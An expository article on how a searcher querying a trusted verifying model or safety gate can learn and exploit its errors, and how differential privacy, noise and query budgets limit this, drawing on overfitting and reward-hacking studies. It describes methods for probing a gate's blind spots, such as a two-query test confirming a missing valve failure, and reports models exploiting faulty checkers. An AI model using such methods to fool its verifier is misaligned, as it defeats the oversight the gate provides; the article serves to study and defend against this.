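# Limiting what a searcher can learn from repeated queries to a trusted model: differential privacy, noise and query budgets

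## Why repeated queries to a trusted model become unsafe

Some designs for safe AI pair an untrusted search for plans with a trusted model of the world, which predicts what each plan would do and approves it only if the prediction is acceptable. Safety then depends on the model's predictions, and every model is wrong somewhere. A search that can submit thousands of plans, using each verdict to choose the next, gathers information about where the model is wrong. It can end with a plan that passes the check but is unsafe in reality. Statisticians face a closely related problem when analysts reuse the same dataset many times. Since 2014 they have developed remedies such as adding random noise to the answers, building test sets that can be reused safely, limiting what leaderboards report, and capping the number of queries. These remedies have proven guarantees and known drawbacks, so one can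 work out fairly exactly how much of their protection carries over to a trusted model.

### The gate and the searcher

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives a general description of such a design, which has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how an AI system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier establishes how well a proposed output meets the specification, relative to the world model. In the formal version, the specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every pair of a policy and a world model, the verifier computes or estimates that number, and the policy is admissible if the number falls in a permitted range. The paper uses the term "gate" because no output reaches the world without the verifier's approval. The system that proposes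 outputs may be a black box, and the design does not depend on how that system was produced.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by strength from level 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to level 10 (a proof short enough for people to read), and they want level 8 or above for strong guarantees. A verifier that runs each plan through many randomly generated cases and counts the failures is nearer to level 3. This is the kind that engineers can build today for a complicated physical system, and the statistics of repeated queries apply most directly to it.

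Dalrymple and colleagues show how to allow for errors in a world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most 0.001 at each step, a plan that provably meets the specification over 100 steps should meet it in reality with probability at least 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 percent. This calculation assumes that the error rate holds for the plan that is carried out. Searching over many plans makes that assumption less safe, because the search favours plans that the model predicts will go well, which can include plans it is wrong about. The paper makes the corresponding point about specifications, citing Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

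For counting queries, the world model, specification and verifier can be treated as a single *verifying model* that takes a plan and returns a score or a verdict. The *searcher* is the engineer, optimisation algorithm or AI system that proposes the plans and sees the answers. An *exploit* is an unsafe plan that the verifying model passes.

The example throughout is a chemical plant. The searcher proposes control plans, which are rules for setting valves, feeds and temperatures. The verifying model holds a set S of n *scenarios*, each a recorded or simulated case such as a pump failure during a cold night. The engineers drew these scenarios independently from a distribution P of operating conditions. The model simulates the plan in every scenario and checks each run against the specification. The score of a plan q, written q(S), is the fraction of runs that fail, and q(P) is the plan's failure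 rate over the whole distribution. The searcher may make k = 10,000 proposals. The plant's owners want every score to lie within a tolerance τ = 0.02 (two percentage points) of the corresponding q(P), and they accept a probability β = 0.05 that at least one of the 10,000 scores misses by more.

### Ten thousand plans on a fixed list

Suppose first that the searcher writes down all 10,000 plans before anyone draws the scenarios. How many scenarios do the owners need? Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent draws strays from its expectation, covers a single plan:

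Pr[ |q(S) − q(P)| > τ ] ≤ 2·exp(−2τ²n)

For one plan at β = 0.05 this asks for about 4,600 scenarios. For k plans one adds up the k separate chances of a miss (the union bound), so the chance of any miss is at most 2k·exp(−2τ²n). Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2k/β) / (2τ²)

which in the example is ln(400,000)/0.0008, or about 16,100 scenarios. The number of plans enters only through its logarithm. Going from one plan to 10,000 multiplies the bill by three and a half, and a million plans would need only about 21,900 scenarios. On these terms a query gate is cheap, and it would be natural to stop worrying about how often the searcher asks.

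### What changes when the searcher reads the answers

A real searcher proposes a plan, looks at the score, and adjusts, rather than working from a fixed list. Its queries are *adaptive*, meaning that each depends on earlier answers and, through them, on the scenarios in S.

The first step fails because Hoeffding's inequality applies only to a plan fixed before the scenarios are drawn. For each such plan, draws of S that give a misleading score are rare, and by the union bound, draws that give a misleading score for any of 10,000 such plans are rare too. But a searcher who has learned something about S can move to a plan whose score on S is misleading. That plan was not on any list when the engineers drew the scenarios. To cover it, the union bound would have to include every plan the searcher might have proposed in response to any possible run of answers, and that collection can be vastly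 larger than k.

*The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) describes the same problem in machine-learning competitions, where teams submit models repeatedly and see each model's score on a hidden test set. The score is a fair estimate of true performance only while the model is independent of that set, and the model is no longer independent once a team changes it in response to a score. The public score can then keep improving while true performance stays the same. Competitions on the platform Kaggle have often revealed this gap, because they rank the final entries on a second, unused test set.

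How large can the gap get? Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, work through a small case that translates to the plant. Say that a plan has d = 9,999 adjustable settings. In any given scenario, turning setting i one way adds some amount xᵢ to the plant's safety margin, and turning it the other way subtracts the same amount. Over the whole distribution the xᵢ are independent standard normal variables with mean zero, so in truth no setting does any good. The searcher does not know this and proceeds sensibly:

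1. It spends 9,999 queries on the average effect of each setting over the 16,100 scenarios. By luck of the draw each average lands a little above or below zero, by about 0.006 on average.
2. It turns every setting in the direction that seemed to help, gives each the same weight 1/√d, and submits the combination as its last query.

The true average effect of the combination is zero, but its average on the n scenarios is √(2d/(πn)), here about 0.63, because the second step makes 9,999 small chance deviations all add in the same direction. Suppose a run fails when the combined effect falls below −1.645. The plan's true failure rate is then 5 percent, but its score is about 1.2 percent. The error is 3.8 points, nearly twice the tolerance that 16,100 scenarios were supposed to ensure, and the plan would pass if the plant's limit were 3 percent. A gate that reveals only failure rates weakens the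 trick but doesn't stop it. If the searcher picks each direction from the failure rate of that setting tried alone, with the same cutoff, the final score is still about 2.6 percent.

Every answer in this example was honest, and nearly all were accurate to within a fraction of the tolerance. The searcher wasn't hostile either, and kept what seemed to work, as almost any optimiser does. The error grows with √(d/n), where d is the number of queries and n is the number of scenarios, so keeping it small requires the number of scenarios to grow in proportion to the number of queries. With the fixed list of queries, it had to grow only with the logarithm of that number.

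A searcher that tries to deceive the gate can do far more harm. In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed that anyone who gets exact averages can reconstruct nearly all of a dataset with a number of questions proportional to its size, even if all the questions are written in advance. Dwork and colleagues point out that one more question is then enough to deceive the gate. In the plant, that question would be a plan that behaves well in the scenarios on file and badly everywhere else.

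The standard remedy is to use fresh data for each adaptive query, which would take 161 million scenarios for 10,000 plans at 16,100 scenarios each. Another is to make the searcher commit to all its plans beforehand, but then it can't use earlier answers to choose later plans, which is most of the reason to search. A third option keeps the scenarios and the adaptive searcher but changes the answers so that they carry very little information about any particular scenario.

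### Differential privacy

Exact answers leak individual records even when each answer looks harmless. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024), in *Differential Privacy*, imagine a firm that announces an average salary of $500,000 across 25 employees, hires one more, and announces $505,000. Anyone can work out that the newcomer earns $630,000. In the plant, a score of 322 failures in 16,100 scenarios followed by 323 in 16,101 reveals that the plan failed in the added scenario. *Differential Privacy* concludes that no scheme with perfectly accurate, deterministic answers can give a privacy guarantee that survives repeated releases, so the answers must include some randomness.

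Differential privacy says how much. Call two sets of scenarios S and S′ adjacent if they differ in a single scenario. A randomized procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all adjacent S and S′ and every set O of possible outputs,

Pr[A(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S′) ∈ O] + δ

The probabilities come only from the procedure's own randomness. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, an output that has probability 20 percent on S′ has at most 22.1 percent on S, so whoever sees the output can hardly tell which of the two sets produced it. The δ term allows for rare breaches and must be much smaller than 1/n, because at around 1/n a procedure could satisfy the definition while publishing a few complete records.

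The usual way to meet the definition is to add noise in proportion to the *sensitivity* of the quantity reported, which is the most it can change when one scenario changes. A plan's score is an average of n zeros and ones, so its sensitivity is 1/n, or about 0.00006 in the example. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017), an updated version of the 2006 paper that introduced the definition, shows that adding noise from a Laplace distribution (two exponential curves back to back) gives ε-differential privacy, with no δ, if the scale of the noise is the sensitivity divided by ε. At ε = 0.1 the scale is 0.0006, and the noise moves the score by less than 0.19 percentage points in 95% of answers, well within a tolerance of two points.

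Gaussian noise also works but requires a positive δ. For ε below 1, a standard deviation of sensitivity × √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε is sufficient. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, that is 0.0033, or a third of a percentage point, so Gaussian noise is worse than Laplace noise for a single score. It is better for many scores. Replacing one scenario may shift all 10,000 scores by 1/n each. Laplace noise must be scaled to the sum of those shifts, 10,000/n, while Gaussian noise need only be scaled to their Euclidean length, 100/n.

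Two properties make the definition useful against an adaptive searcher. One is *composition*, which says that privacy losses accumulate in a predictable way even when each query depends on earlier answers. In the simplest version they add: two answers at ε = 0.1 cost 0.2 together. A sharper theorem, which Dwork and colleagues restate in their paper on adaptive analysis, says that k answers at (ε, δ) each are together (ε′, kδ + δ′)-differentially private, where

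ε′ = ε·√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

for any δ′ > 0 that one cares to choose. For 10,000 answers at ε = 0.001, δ = 0 and δ′ = 10⁻⁶, plain addition gives a total of 10 and the sharper theorem gives 0.54. The total that the owners are prepared to allow over all answers is the *privacy budget*. It is not free. At ε = 0.001 per answer the Laplace noise on 16,100 scenarios has a scale of about six percentage points, which swamps the tolerance, so the owners would have to buy more scenarios or give fewer answers.

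The other property is *post-processing*. Anything computed from a private output, without using the data again, is private to the same degree. With the 10,000 answers and their total of (0.54, 10⁻⁶), if the searcher would choose a certain plan with probability 1 percent given one set of scenarios, it would choose that plan with probability at most about 1.7 percent given an adjacent set. This holds however clever the searcher is and whatever it already knows, provided that the answers are its only access to the scenarios. The gate's designers therefore don't need to know how the searcher thinks, which is a large advantage if the searcher is an AI system that nobody understands well.

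Differential privacy was invented to protect people whose records are in databases, and that is still its main use. The US Census Bureau applied it to the 2020 census, and *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), published by the American standards agency NIST, gives guidance to organisations that have to judge a vendor's claims about it. Dwork and colleagues made the first general use of it against adaptive overfitting, in work on statistical validity that they began to circulate in 2014. Specialists already knew that a private procedure does not overfit *on average*. Dwork and colleagues showed that a query produced by a private procedure has, with high probability, nearly the same average on the sample as on the distribution behind it, which Hoeffding's inequality no longer guarantees when queries are chosen adaptively.

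The same tools may hide only some of a verifying model's mistakes from a searcher. An example from the paper that introduced the definition of differential privacy suggests why. An insurer knows that Alice smokes. A differentially private study shows that smoking is associated with lung disease, and the insurer concludes that Alice is at risk. The study has not breached Alice's privacy, because the insurer would have drawn the same conclusion if she had never taken part. Differential privacy hides individual records but is meant to leave general facts visible. A verifying model can be wrong because of accidents in the n scenarios that the engineers happened to draw (sampling error), or because its simulator misrepresents the plant in every scenario (systematic error). Only sampling error resembles Alice's record, so differential privacy may help hide it but would leave systematic error for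 the searcher to find.

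## Finding out which kind of error the verifying model makes

Sampling error and systematic error add up to the total error of a plan's score. Write r(q) for the failure rate that plan q would have in the real plant. The total is then

q(S) − r(q) = [q(S) − q(P)] + [q(P) − r(q)]

where the first bracket is the sampling error and the second is the systematic error. A negative total is the dangerous kind, because the plan looks safer than it is. Systematic error can come from the simulator's physics or from the distribution P itself, for instance if the engineers took all their records from mild winters.

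A gate that adds noise reports an answer a in place of q(S), which brings in one more gap, a − q(S). A theorem by Jung, Ligett and colleagues (2019), in *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees*, shows which of these gaps privacy controls. It has two conditions. The answers must be *sample accurate*, meaning that whatever the searcher asks, every answer lies within α of q(S), except with probability β. The *transcript*, which is the full list of queries and answers, must also reveal little about the scenarios. To check this, average a plan's score over all the scenario sets that could have led to the transcript, weighted by how likely each is. The result must lie within ε of q(P), except with probability δ. Differential privacy guarantees this, with slightly different constants. Then, for any c > 0,

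Pr[ some answer a misses its q(P) by more than α + c + ε ] ≤ β/c + δ

The real failure rate r(q) appears nowhere in the theorem. The result holds for every distribution P and every query that gives each scenario a number between 0 and 1, so it holds just as well when a faulty simulator produces the numbers. Putting the systematic error back gives

|a − r(q)| ≤ (α + c + ε) + |q(P) − r(q)|

The plant's owners can shrink the bracket by running more scenarios and tuning the noise, but nothing they do to the answers changes the last term. If the simulator puts a plan's failure rate at 1 percent and the true rate is 7 percent, a good noisy mechanism returns an answer close to 1 percent. Noise heavy enough to hide that six-point error would also hide a six-point difference between a good plan and a bad one, which would make the gate useless.

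### A lucky plan and a missing valve failure

Suppose the plant's limit is a failure rate of 3 percent, and two plans pass.

One plan is the combination of 9,999 settings that the searcher fitted to its 16,100 scenarios. It fails in 5 percent of conditions but scored 1.2 percent on those scenarios. The simulator is accurate for this plan, and only the draw of scenarios was misleading. If the engineers score the plan on another 16,100 randomly drawn scenarios, the new score has a 95 percent chance of falling between about 4.7 and 5.3 percent, and the gate will reject the plan.

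The other plan runs the reactor hot, and in 60 percent of the scenarios the rising pressure opens a relief valve once. In the simulator the valve always closes again, and the plan fails in 1 percent of scenarios for unrelated reasons. The real valve sticks open one time in ten, which counts as a failure, so the plan's real failure rate is about 7 percent. Running fresh scenarios in the simulator does not correct this error. A new set of 16,100 will nearly always give a score between 0.8 and 1.2 percent, and a set a hundred times as large will give a score within a few hundredths of a point of 1 percent. More scenarios would make the owners more confident in a score that is still about six points too low.

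Searching makes matters worse even if nobody means harm. If running hot raises output and the simulator doesn't penalise opening the valve, an optimiser that maximises output will drift towards plans that open it more and more. A searcher who does mean harm, and who knows that valves stick, can confirm the omission in two queries, one for a plan that never opens the valve and one for a similar plan that opens it in every scenario. The scores should differ by about ten points, and a tolerance of two points can't hide that they don't. Limiting the number of bits in the transcript doesn't solve this either, because the resulting bounds also concern sampling error.

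A relief valve of this kind played a part in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the valve opened as pressure rose but then stuck open, and that deficient training had left the operators unprepared. According to Devanney's *A Little Background*, the simulator on which operators trained always moved pressure and water level in the same direction. With the valve stuck open, pressure can fall while the water level rises. More hours on that simulator would have made the operators more confident in a rule that didn't hold during the accident. The action plan that followed included the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Task I.A.4*, which called for a study of the weaknesses of training simulators and aimed for realistic training in combinations of failures and errors.

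### Errors that begin as chance and then stay put

Some errors are neither clearly sampling errors nor clearly systematic ones. Suppose that part of the simulator is a neural network. Its training starts from random numbers generated from a *seed*, and a different seed would have given a network with somewhat different blind spots. The engineers train the network once and then use it for every query, so a blind spot that came from the seed is random in origin but stays the same across queries.

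An error that comes from the network's training seed behaves like sampling error for a searcher who has not yet asked anything. The searcher can't know where this seed's blind spots are, so a plan written before any queries will hit one only by chance. But the network makes the same mistake every time, so as the answers come in, the searcher can locate the mistake and build on it, just as it could with the missing valve failure. Retraining with a new seed would remove this blind spot, but it would not put the valve failure back into the simulator.

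Differential privacy could in principle protect the seed as it protects scenarios, but here the sample is a single network. Replacing that network can change a score by any amount, so noise large enough to hide the seed would also hide the score. Averaging over m networks with independent seeds reduces the sensitivity to 1/m. At ε = 0.1, answering just one query with a 95 percent chance that the noise stays under two points takes about 1,500 separately trained networks. An error from a seed therefore counts as sampling error only if the gate holds many independently seeded networks and no answer depends much on any one of them, or if the engineers train a network from a new seed after the searcher has committed to its plan.

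Experiments on language models suggest that both kinds of blind spot are common. A *reward model* is a network that scores a language model's answers in place of a human judge, and developers train language models to get high scores from it. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that training a language model hard to score well under one reward model could fail to improve its score under another reward model trained on the same data. When this happens, the gains are specific to the first reward model. Combining several reward models helped, and it helped more when they differed from the start of their initial training (pretraining) than when they differed only in the final stage. But some exploits worked against every combination because all the reward models made similar mistakes.

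### Leaky test suites as rewards

Experiments are needed to find out whether a search will actually exploit a persistent error, and computer code is a convenient setting for them. Developers train language models to program by rewarding any program that passes a set of tests. The test suite acts as a small verifying model, and a wrong program that passes is an exploit. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, and found that 28.5 percent had tests that accepted an incorrect solution. The figure was 25 percent for 20 tasks from another collection, R2E-Gym.

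Much of the earlier work on faulty rewards treated the errors as random noise, with each verdict liable to flip on each attempt. Such noise largely averages out over training. In *Rate or Fate?*, a theoretical analysis, Rad, Filom and colleagues find that it only slows learning if the checker still accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, but reverses learning if the checker accepts wrong answers more often. A weak test suite's errors are not random, because it accepts the same wrong program every time.

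*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and consistent errors directly by planting them in a perfect checker for sums of decimal numbers. Random flips delayed training but barely affected the final performance of either model tested. Consistent false passes did lasting damage. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", performance levelled off below what it should have reached. When the word was "python", performance fell to almost nothing, because the model began writing code-like text and making up the output. The checker's initial error rate poorly predicted the damage. A checker that accepted answers slightly too high or slightly too low did less harm than one that accepted only those on one side, although the one-sided checker made fewer mistakes at the start.

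Those errors were artificial, but Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, ran a similar comparison with the natural errors of MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Two copies of each model trained on the same 250 exercises, with the same seeds and computing power. One copy was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per exercise, and the other for passing a different set of about 105 per exercise. Zhang used five seeds and 400 training steps for each of three small models (Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, deepseek-coder-1.3b and Llama-3.2-1B), then tested all of them on 292 unseen exercises using the larger kind of test set.

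Zhang registered the main measurements in advance, along with a margin of 1.5 percentage points below which the harm from leaky tests would count as small. Two preliminary checks were meant to confirm, on small samples, that programs labelled as false passes were really wrong. Both failed because the labels were unreliable. Zhang had not yet seen any outcomes, and replaced the samples with an audit of every false pass in the first model's training.

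On the unseen exercises, the first model did only 0.20 points worse after training on leaky tests, with an upper bound of 0.75. The leak was still real, since the leaky tests gave 8.37 points more reward than the larger set did, and the audit classed 47.57 percent of the 2,821 false passes as plainly wrong code. The rest included correct programs that faulty extra tests had rejected. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per exercise from the model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger set. This count predicted the later share of false passes, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

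Zhang found no sign that the models learned to seek out the leaks. The share of false passes didn't rise over 400 steps, or in new 800-step runs with two of the models, although for Llama the test was too weak to rule out a moderate rise. The untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs. Training seems to have kept rewarding mistakes the models already made rather than teaching them new ones, though Zhang labels that part of the analysis exploratory.

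A likely reason the planted errors did so much more damage is that one magic word worked on every sum, while each leak in MBPP helped with only one exercise. In the largest leak, the 55 wrong programs that Zhang confirmed were all different, which leaves a model little to learn. The missing valve failure is more like the magic word, since any plan can use it. Unlike a training run, a gate must pass only safe plans, so a good average is not enough. On the exercises that Zhang's early check had marked as leaky, 45.9 percent of the rewarded programs were false passes, compared with 2.1 percent elsewhere.

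Zhang's models were also tiny by the standards of 2026, and the exercises were short. *The Verification Horizon*, a 2026 paper on rewards for coding agents, argues that every verifier only approximates what people want, that optimisation widens the gap, and that no fixed reward stays effective as the system it trains becomes more capable. Zhang's results don't contradict this, since they cover one narrow range of ability.

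### Telling the errors apart

The owners of the plant never see r(q), so they have to find out indirectly which kind of error the verifying model makes. They can do this in three steps, each taking more work than the last, starting with the plans the searcher finally chose.

To rebuild the model, the engineers draw new scenarios, retrain every learned component with new seeds, and score the plans again without showing the searcher the results. Because the plans were fixed before the new draw, this test needs fewer scenarios than one in which the searcher can adapt its plans to the results. About 10,400 scenarios are enough to score 100 finalists to within two points, with a 5 percent chance that any score is off by more. If a plan passed the old model and fails the new one by a wide margin, the error came from the old draw or the old seed. Changing the scenarios and the seeds separately shows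 which.

Rebuilding the model, however many times, will not add the missing valve failure. It also will not remove a chance pattern in the historical records if the "new" scenarios only reshuffle the same few winters.

**The engineers can compare the model with one that other people designed.** A second team, working from different equations and data, may well have included sticking valves, and its model would then put the hot-running plan at about 7 percent. The two models will disagree a little about everything, so it helps to compare them on ordinary plans as well as on the searcher's favourites. If they disagree much more on the favourites, the search has probably found a fault in the model it was querying. The engineers can also make this comparison before the search begins, as Zhang did, to learn where the weak spots are, but small samples limit what they learn. On one of Zhang's exercises,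 only four of the 16 sampled programs passed the original tests. None of the four was a false pass, but that is still consistent with a true false-pass rate as high as 60 percent.

A disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong, as Zhang's faulty extra tests illustrate. Two models can also agree because they share an error. Dalrymple and colleagues note that two redundant safeguards, each failing one time in n, fail together only one time in n² if their failures are independent, and the failures of models built from the same textbooks rarely are. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal an error that all the models share. Each model's score for a plan is the true value plus an error, so adding any amount h to the true value and subtracting h from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged. If two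 models both report a failure rate of 1 percent, their scores are therefore equally consistent with a true rate of 1 percent and with a true rate of 7 percent that both underestimate by six points. Only evidence from outside the models, or an extra assumption about their errors, can distinguish the two cases.

Comparing the model with reality requires trials, which are slow and sometimes dangerous. If the hot-running plan really fails 7 percent of the time, the engineers need 42 trials for a 95 percent chance of seeing even one failure. One failure would be only weak evidence that the rate is that high, because a plan with a true rate of 1 percent would produce at least one in 42 trials about a third of the time. Showing that a plan meets the 3 percent limit takes 99 trials in a row without a failure. Testing parts is often cheaper, but someone has to suspect the right part first. Opening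 the valve 60 times on a test bench, for example, should make it stick about six times.

Trials miss failures too rare to show up in the number of trials run, and failures in conditions that didn't occur. Their results also go out of date. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has driven a million miles safely. That record is no longer a reliable guide if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars. Measurement is also difficult, because independent noise in the measure of truth looks exactly like an error common to all the models, as Afrin and Shihab show. They propose a correction that uses two independent measures, but when they tried it on mathematics problems with 80 pairs of answers, the bound was too loose to be informative. They estimate that a useful bound would need about 100,000 pairs.

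Even a few real outcomes can help if the search itself uses them. Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty checker with a perfect one at every tenth training step, which mostly repaired the runs that had levelled off. The runs that had collapsed needed the perfect checker every second step. In most cases the models kept using the trick that fooled the faulty checker, but combined it with correct arithmetic.

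### Whether world models can be accurate enough

Sceptics of verified AI safety think that the systematic error will stay large for any system that matters. A proof applies to a set of equations, and the equations only approximate the plant. A real valve, for example, may have a manufacturing defect that the model leaves out. Even perfect equations would need measurements of the starting conditions that nobody has. The problem is worst where the stakes are highest, as in predicting what a new virus would do to a person. In 2022 a leading simulation of a single, deliberately simple cell covered 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has some 36 trillion cells. Formal verification does work on spacecraft software, but it establishes only that the code is correct, which doesn't guarantee that a lander won't crash.

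Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a guarantee weakens where the model is less reliable. They add that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world that may be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Both points are fair, but neither reduces the systematic error. They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably would be evidence that accurate models are possible. That may be true, but it doesn't mean the gate has one, and the gate needs to be right about every plan it might pass, while the searcher needs to be right about only one.

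Dalrymple and colleagues' most useful reply is that the model should, where feasible, *over-approximate* what can happen instead of aiming for accuracy. It should allow for more bad outcomes than reality would produce. For people and other systems too complex to predict, they suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours and requiring a plan to be safe under all of them. In the model of the plant, the engineers would let the valve stick whenever it opens, without needing to know how often it really does, and the hot-running plan would fail at once. If the model is pessimistic about every plan, q(P) is never below r(q). The owners then lose some good plans to the systematic error, but the searcher has no exploit to find, however many questions it asks.

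A model that is too pessimistic rejects everything, since pipes can also burst and sensors can give false readings. Pessimism also protects only against failures that someone thought to include. An engineer who forgot that valves can stick would leave that out of the pessimistic model too. The method therefore depends heavily on whether people can list the ways a system might fail before a search finds one they missed. This is realistic for a plant whose valves and pumps are all in a catalogue. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that people could write an accurate enough model of human users, the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem by hand, and they expect that machine learning would have to supply it. The gate would then also have any blind spots that came from the training data and the seed.

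## Judging how strongly a search will overfit its validation data

The plan with 9,999 settings looked 3.8 points safer than it was, but statisticians built that example to show how large sampling error can get. To guard against such error, the plant's owners must supply more scenarios, accept less accuracy or allow fewer queries, so they need to know whether ordinary searchers overfit in a similar way. Most of the evidence comes from machine learning, where researchers adjust a model, score it on a *validation set* of examples kept out of training, and adjust it again, usually with no formal protection against overfitting.

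### Communities that share a test set

Researchers in image recognition spent almost a decade tuning models against the same two benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for each. They took images from the original sources and repeated the original labelling procedure, collecting 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Every model they tried did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

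The drop doesn't follow the pattern expected from overfitting, despite its size. Later models had been through more rounds of tuning, so overfitting should have hurt them most, yet they tended to lose least. A one-point lead on the old CIFAR-10 test became a lead of about 1.7 points on the new one (1.1 points for ImageNet), and the rankings barely changed. Chance can't explain the drop either, because with 10,000 images it rarely moves a score by more than a point. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They could recover the old ImageNet scores almost exactly by using only the easiest images they had collected. The drop therefore came mostly from a change in the distribution, even though they had tried hard to copy the original. Engineers who collect fresh scenarios for the plant by repeating an old procedure may see a similar drop, and could wrongly blame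 the searcher for it.

Kaggle's two test sets mostly avoid this problem, because the platform usually divides one collection of examples at random into a public set for the running scores and a private set for the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. The gap between them was small in most competitions, though Hardt had warned about it. One competition drew 35,247 submissions to a public set of 249,344 examples, with little sign of overfitting even among the top tenth. Another drew 24,263 submissions to a public set of only 3,171 examples. Among its top entries, the two scores differed by about one point, and the private score tended to be higher.

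Some gaps were larger than chance alone would produce, so contestants probably did overfit slightly. The five accuracy competitions with the largest gaps all had some defect. One had a non-random split, three had a public or private set of about 200 examples or fewer, and one had about 4,000 recordings from only seven people. The plant's 16,100 scenarios may likewise be as easy to overfit as a much smaller set, since they are based on a handful of winters. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum, and they question whether limiting reuse makes results more reliable at all. *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025) reviewed the platform's first 15 years and also found that contestants' models generalise well on average.

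A search overfits a small public set more easily. Kooklan (2026), in *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound*, analysed a single Kaggle entry that placed 69th of 690. The paper worked out how individual changes affected the entry's scores on the public set of 103 images and the private set of 206. Correcting for the shape of the pixels improved the public score by 0.029 and the private score by 0.037. Of 20 finer corrections made late in the competition, only nine moved both scores in the same direction, about what chance would give.

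A 2025 competition for AI agents that maintain industrial equipment used 11 public scenarios and 11 hidden ones. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026), in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge*, report that the average planning score fell from 54.0 on the public scenarios to 42.7 on the hidden ones. For execution, the public scores of 13 teams had no detectable correlation with their hidden scores. Both results may have more to do with the choice and number of scenarios than with overfitting, because the hidden scenarios covered kinds of equipment that contestants had not seen, and with only 11 scenarios a single success changes a score by about nine points.

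### The luckiest of many scores

Picking the best of many scores inflates it even if the searcher never reacts to a score along the way. Economists know this as the *winner's curse*, because the highest bidder at an auction is often the one who most overestimated the prize. Suppose that k plans all have the same true failure rate p and that their scores err independently. On average, the best score then beats the truth by about

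mₖ · √(p(1 − p)/n)

The square root is the standard deviation of one score, and mₖ is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. mₖ is about 1.5 for 10 plans, 2.5 for 100, 3.9 for 10,000 and 4.9 for a million.

For plans that fail in 5 percent of conditions, a score on 16,100 scenarios has a standard deviation of 0.17 points. The luckiest of 10,000 such plans should score about 4.3 percent, still exceeding a limit of 3 percent. The earlier bound for a fixed list of plans already allows for this error. But with 1,000 scenarios, the luckiest plan should score around 2.5 percent and pass. With 100 scenarios, about 59 of the 10,000 plans would have no recorded failures.

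The ARC Prize, a contest to solve abstract puzzles, used a private test set of 100 tasks, which had produced roughly 10,000 reported scores by 2024. If every entry had a true accuracy of 50 percent and made independent errors, the best would have scored about 69 percent by luck. Real entries differed in ability and made many of the same mistakes, so selecting the best score must have inflated it by less than this example suggests.

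In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much selecting the top model inflates its score on real language-model leaderboards. They repeatedly drew a smaller random sample of a benchmark's tasks, found the top model on that sample, and measured how far its score there exceeded its score on the full set. After rescaling for the sample size, they estimated an inflation of 0.9 points for the leaders of SWE-bench Verified, where 173 models had attempted 500 tasks. The formula for equal and independent models would give almost five points. The estimate is lower because most of the 173 models were too far behind to win by luck, and because models that succeed on the same tasks tend to gain or lose together when the sample changes.

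Estimates of the inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points across 14 benchmarks. Even 0.9 points can decide who leads, since seven of the 13 rises in the top score on SWE-bench Verified in 2025 were smaller than that. Keeping the tasks secret doesn't remove the inflation, because it comes from which tasks happened to be drawn, not from anyone's knowledge of them. Adding tasks reduces the inflation, but halving it takes four times as many.

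### Hyperparameter and architecture search

In the plant, picking the luckiest of 10,000 plans gains about 0.7 points, while the adaptive recipe gained 3.8 points from the same number of queries. Automated searches in machine learning can overfit in either way. Many of them choose *hyperparameters*, which are settings, such as a network's size, that training does not adjust. A random search ignores earlier scores when it chooses settings, so it overfits only by selecting the luckiest result. Bayesian optimisation uses a statistical model of earlier scores to choose which settings to try next, so it also overfits by adapting to those scores.

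Gavin Cawley and Nicola Talbot warned in 2010 that a search can overfit its validation data. In their experiments on synthetic data, validation performance could keep improving while test performance got worse, but they had less evidence from real data. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer later reanalysed seven large collections of real tuning runs in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025). All of these runs used random search or a fixed grid.

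They measured *overtuning*, the share of its best real improvement that a search later lost by moving to settings with a luckier validation score. Suppose the default settings have a true error of 10 percent, and the search's top-scoring settings have a true error of 6 percent at one point but 7 percent at the end. The search has lost one of the four points it gained, so its overtuning is 0.25. A value above 1 means the final settings are worse than the default. About 60 percent of runs had no overtuning, and about 10 percent had a value above 1. These figures exclude the 38.5 percent of runs in which tuning never improved much on the default.

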